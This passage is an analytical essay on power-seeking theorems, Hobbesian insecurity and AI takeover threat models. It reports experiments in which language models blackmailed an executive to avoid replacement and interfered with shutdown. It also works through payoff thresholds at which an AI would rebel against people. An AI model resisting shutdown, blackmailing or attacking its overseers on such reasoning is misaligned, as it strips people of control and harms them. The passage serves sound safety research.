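However, constant-sum games assume that the players' interests are completely opposed, whereas two neighbours in Hobbes's state of nature would both be better off at peace. Tarsney describes the opposite extreme, a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings by speaking up. Each friend has absolute power in Tarsney's sense, without reducing the others' power. He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things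 and won't defer to each other.

### Counting sheep

Thorstad tests the theorems with a thought experiment. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave, though it can move between any two of them in one step. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and most reward functions then favour entering it. In the example with three doors, four dream states would be enough for this. The best of the seven permanent states would be a dream state in four cases out of seven, and Dreamland would have a POWER of 4/5, compared with 3/4 for the room.

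If real agents would behave like this, developers could remove the danger by offering them Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that the dreams are much alike, then we also can't infer much from the number of states about how the agent would treat shutdown.

Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, and it seems right. The count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. An agent that wants paperclips gets none in any dream, so for its purposes Dreamland is a single state. It would still have a reason to avoid both Dreamland and shutdown, but that reason comes from what it wants, as with Omohundro's chess robot, and doesn't depend on how many states there are.

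Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also questions what rearranged rewards can tell us about any given agent. The agent maximises the rewards it has, so what it would do under rearranged ones has no bearing on its choices. Counting the arrangements could help someone predict what developers will build, but only if the developers might easily have produced one of the others.

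Thorstad considers whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. As with shutdown and the three doors, 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange those values among the options favour a crime. But Thorstad didn't come to prefer helping by luck, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but showing it would take evidence about designers and training. The theorems still give someone without that evidence a reason to expect an agent to avoid shutdown.

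### Turner's later doubts

Turner came to doubt whether a reward function describes what a trained system wants. Rewards during training make a system more likely to repeat whatever led to them. It doesn't follow that the system will want the reward or act as an optimal policy for it would. The agent that collected keys and ignored the chests is a simple example, since an optimal policy would have opened the chests.

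Turner later added a warning above Stavrianos's post, in which he calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. He compares a reward to a learning rate, which sets how strongly each piece of training data changes the system. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) wrote that because of this misconception he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He was still concerned about some risks, including people deliberately creating agentic systems.

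None of this affects the proofs, but it weakens the case for applying them to trained systems. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli had already dropped the assumption that agents are optimal and considered decision-makers that ranged from optimal to random. They speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into a system, so that most settings would still produce agents that seek power. A prediction about real systems needs this link between rewards and goals.

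### When power is nearly absolute

Tarsney avoids the problem of rewards by starting from an agent's preferences over final outcomes and assuming almost nothing about those preferences. He finds that, without more information, no measure of power can rank every pair of options so that agents are always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one.

His proof uses two kinds of control. With ten possible outcomes, an agent might be able to rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Or it might be able to give any one outcome a 1/4 chance, leaving each of the others with 1/12. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest would choose the first kind of control. The second is better for an agent that wants only one outcome, because ruling out a different outcome would give the one it wants only a 1/9 chance. Someone would have to decide which reward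 functions to average over before using POWER to assign a number to each option.

The difficulty disappears for an agent that could bring about any outcome, because that ability includes both kinds of control. In the example with three doors, suppose a fourth door led from the room to the shutdown state. The agent could then enter the room and lose at most one step's reward, whatever its goal. For this reason, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

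## When insecurity gives an AI system a reason to seek power

In the room with three doors, a guard was worth having only because the agent could lose its choice. An AI system has a Hobbesian reason to seek power if four things are true:

1. It has a goal that it could still advance later.
2. It might lose the means of doing so, because people shut it down, replace it or retrain it, or because a rival system takes those means.
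3. More power would make the loss less likely.
4. No cheaper form of assurance would work as well.

If one of these is false, only the usefulness argument could still apply.

### Testing the conditions

Many AI systems may fail the first condition. In an essay on when to worry about AI systems seeking power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, where extra computing power might help but there may be no time to get it. He sees no strong commercial case for building systems that care about the unlimited future. But customers may well want an AI that helps a company grow over five years, and training could accidentally produce a longer time horizon, for instance if a system learned a version of harmlessness that covered harm in the distant future. The system must also act on plans, stick to them, and consider seeking power as one of its options.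 A language model that can make plans isn't necessarily following one when it writes a sentence.

The second condition looks easy to meet. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that a company whose AI system shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent. Software companies routinely replace old versions.

Like Omohundro and Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base a system's reason to survive on its goals rather than on a survival instinct (*Instrumental Convergence*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). On that reasoning, a system loses nothing when an equally capable successor with the same goal takes over. But if people retrain it to want something else, that is a total loss by the standard of its old goal, even if the computer never stops running.

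Copies complicate this further. If three copies share a goal and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being deleted, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. If one company can delete them all at once, the chance could still be 10 per cent. Carlsmith notes that each copy might instead want power for itself, like clones of a psychopathic egoist, in which case every new copy is a rival.

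The third condition can fail because seeking power attracts enemies. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI system that killed one chief executive to avoid shutdown would face reprisals from a much broader coalition. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to foresee this and hide what it is doing until nobody can stop it. A less capable system might not manage that. It may be safer keeping the power it has if a small gain would make it a target and only a much larger one would protect it.

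### How much power is enough

Whether a system meets the fourth condition depends on what protection costs. The following model is only an illustration, and none of the authors discussed here uses it, though economists study contests with formulas of this kind. An agent has means worth 100 to it and a rival with power *r*. If the agent has power *x*, it keeps its means with probability *x*/(*x* + *r*). Each unit of power costs *c*, so the agent chooses *x* to maximise

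$$100\,\frac{x}{x+r}-cx, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad x=\sqrt{\frac{100r}{c}}-r .$$

Suppose the rival's power is fixed at 4 and the agent gives up 1 unit of value for each unit of power it acquires. The agent stops at 16 units of power, where it has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its means. A seventeenth would raise that chance by just under one percentage point, which is worth slightly less than 1 unit of value. The agent is still insecure, but it would lose more than it gained by removing the remaining danger.

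If the rival can choose too, each responds to the other. Two rivals with the same costs and the same amount at stake end up with equal power and even chances.

| | Cost per unit | Agent's power | Rival's power | Agent's chance of keeping its means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's power fixed | 1 | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Rival's power fixed | 0.01 | 196 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Both choose | 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.50 |
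| Both choose | 0.01 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, the cost of each unit of power falls to a hundredth of what it was. Each side still spends 25 and acquires a hundred times as much power, but neither is any safer. This resembles "power after power" more closely than anything a lone agent does in the model. But even here, each side stops acquiring more power unless the cost keeps falling.

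A growing rival has a more limited effect. As the rival's power rises from 4 to 25, the agent's best response rises from 16 to 25. Beyond that, the agent acquires less power because each unit adds less protection, and if the rival reaches 100, the agent acquires none. A growing rival would keep the agent acquiring power indefinitely only if costs also fell or the stakes also rose.

The agent may also value what it gains, as Hobbes's miser did. Suppose the agent gives up 2 units of value to gain each unit of power, and each unit of power is worth 1 to it if it keeps it. Against a rival with 4 units of power, the agent now stops at about 16 units, compared with 10 if it valued power only as protection. It would never stop if it gave up less for each unit than the unit was worth, but then it would keep gaining power even without a rival, which is the usefulness argument again.

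So insecurity alone gives an agent a reason to acquire some power and then stop. But an AI system could acquire a great deal of power before stopping if it can copy software using almost no resources, or if Bostrom is right about how few resources an expanding singleton would need to use.

### Stopping rivals before they exist

In the model, if the rival stays at 4, the agent spends 16 for an 80 per cent chance of keeping 100, which nets it 64 on average. Against an equal that also arms, it nets only 25. It would therefore spend up to 39 to prevent the weak rival from becoming an equal.

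Yudkowsky and Soares make a version of this argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI). If people can build one ASI, they can build a second, which might destroy the first or force it to divide the universe's resources. The first therefore has a reason to stop all other projects, including its own developer's, from producing a competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "an urgent goal, with a deadline that the ASI doesn't control," and think it might force a young system to act before it is ready.

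This is very close to Hobbes's anticipation, or striking first. But only part of the argument depends on insecurity. A system that doesn't want to share resources is motivated by gain, and it would have the same reason to exclude a harmless rival. Once it has permanently prevented people from building competitors, or has become so strong that no competitor could inconvenience it, it no longer needs protection from rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares still expect it to go on to claim the stars, because more resources help with most goals.

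Some people hope that several superintelligences could keep one another in check. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a coalition would have the same reason to keep out newcomers. If four members share the resources equally, admitting another as an equal would reduce each member's share from a quarter to a fifth.

Whether insecurity would make an AI system fight depends on its alternatives. Shulman compares the value the system expects from cooperating with the value it expects from attacking, given that the attack might fail. Carlsmith considers more factors: how good the system's best peaceful option is, how much it wants power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. He compares the system to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but has a 50 per cent chance of failing or getting caught.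 Even if she got away with it, she would have to live on the run. Her decision depends partly on how much she likes her job.

Suppose a successful rebellion is worth 100 to an AI system with no scruples, and a failed one is worth nothing. If continuing to work for people is worth 60, the system should rebel only if its chance of success exceeds 60 per cent. If it expects people to delete it next week, continuing might be worth only 5, and then a 6 per cent chance is enough. Insecurity matters here mainly because it makes the peaceful option worse, so even a weak system might rebel despite poor odds. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that punishment cannot deter a system that already expects people to destroy it.

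Shulman's proposals would make peace a better option for an AI system. He suggests building systems whose demands for resources people could easily meet, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what a system gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning. Neither proposal helps much with a system that wants unlimited resources and expects to win easily.

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI takeover assumes a system so powerful that it is almost sure to succeed and has many ways to do so. Such a system needn't worry about failing, and it can probably find a way that doesn't violate its scruples, so it needs only a slight preference for having taken over. But a system that strong has little to fear from people as they are. It would be insecure mainly because people might build rivals to it, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about rivals matters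 so much. A weaker system has more to fear, but it also has more reason to expect that an attempt to gain power will fail.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if progress were very fast. Other AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to strengthen computer security and watch for misbehaviour. He worries that people would then depend on those systems too. If the systems joined forces, or each stopped working for people, the outcome could be as bad as a takeover by one.

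### A common power for people and AI systems

Hobbes's people could escape their insecurity by obeying a ruler who protected them all. Salib and Goldstein, citing Hobbes among others, describe the legal relationship between people and AI systems as a "state of nature", because an AI system is property and has no rights or duties of its own. They model what could happen between people and an AI system of roughly human ability that is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones people want it to have. In their model, shutting the system down or retraining it counts as an attack by people.

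| | AI system attacks | AI system leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI system 0 |
| People leave it alone | People 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the numbers, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models are possible. They chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

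A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left in which to sue. Hobbes made much the same complaint about covenants that no power enforces. Giving AI systems a right not to be switched off or reprogrammed is also a fragile solution. With the payoffs above, people could treat an obedient system well enough to make it prefer obedience, and still come out ahead. But if the payoff from a one-sided attack were 3,999 rather than 5,000, this would be impossible, because the system would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which together exceed the 3,999 available. People might also withdraw the right later, especially if they expected the system to become stronger than they are.

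Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A system could then sell a new vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. They assign each trade a payoff of 3 for each side. After 1,667 trades, each side would have gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

But the system has to survive long enough to make those trades. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance before each new trade that its owner would replace it, it could expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000, and attacking would still be worth more. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but with this risk, the expected total never exceeds 3,000, however long the series could run. With their numbers, trading would be worth more than attacking only if the risk per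 trade were below about 6 in 10,000. These numbers are only schematic, but any system too insecure to expect a long future gains little from the promise of long-term trade. Contract rights would therefore need to come with some protection against replacement, which trade itself might provide by giving people a reason to keep the system running.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side has to trust the other, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, cooperating is better only if the chance that the other side attacks at the outset is below one half. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to five sixths. Salib and Goldstein think law could help by showing each side that the other intends to cooperate.

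The courts in Salib and Goldstein's proposal would do only part of what Hobbes wanted from a sovereign. They could enforce small bargains between people and AI systems, but they couldn't stop a system able to overpower the state behind them. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to a system that strong, and that a weaker system could use its earnings to become that strong. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as not buying weapons and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. Once a system had property, courts could fine it for breaking these rules. How well the fines deterred it would depend on how much it still needed what people could offer.

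### Experiments that vary the threat

Early simulations were based on Hobbes's story. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, simple learning agents cooperated more when they could vote for a sovereign that changed their rewards. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, put nine language-model agents in a world with scarce food and land. The agents robbed one another at first, and later accepted one agent as sovereign in return for protection. But the researchers had told the agents to care about survival, peace and status, so we can learn little from the simulation about what AI systems pursue without such instructions.

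Experiments on shutdown and replacement test the insecurity argument more directly, especially when they include a comparison without the threat. Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) gave 16 models control of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that the company's new direction conflicted with the goal it had been given. It also found information it could use to blackmail the executive. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of trials. The models did not attempt it when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals.

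Either motive alone was enough for many of the models. Some resorted to blackmail even when the emails said that the replacement would pursue the same goal. The insecurity argument doesn't explain this if a model cares only about its goal, because the replacement wouldn't threaten that goal. The model might have doubted the emails or cared about its own survival. It might also have imitated the many people and fictional machines in its training data that fight being replaced.

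The results give some reason to doubt that the models were playing along with an obvious test. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the trials in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. However, the scenarios left the models few other ways to protect themselves, so they offer little evidence about how often a system would choose blackmail if it had an easier option.

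In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of Palisade Research, gave models simple tasks but no long-term goal, and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown even when instructed to allow it, in one case in 97 per cent of trials. Models were more likely to resist when told that they would never run again, as one would expect if they cared about survival. But the wording and position of the instruction also had a large effect on how often they resisted.

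Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, argued that the models resisted shutdown because it was unclear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they specified that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive, though Palisade still found some resistance under explicit instructions.

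In both sets of experiments, the models were protecting a position they already had. Neither study measured whether a model would gather more and more power as the threat grew, so they don't test the claim that insecurity leads to endless acquisition.

An older experiment recounted by Salib and Goldstein comes closer. Researchers trained an AI system to collect apples and avoid monsters in a simple game, where it could also pick up shields to protect itself from attack. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were useless there. Apparently, it had learned in training to seek shields for their own sake. If more capable systems learn in the same way, removing threats to them later might not stop them from seeking protection.
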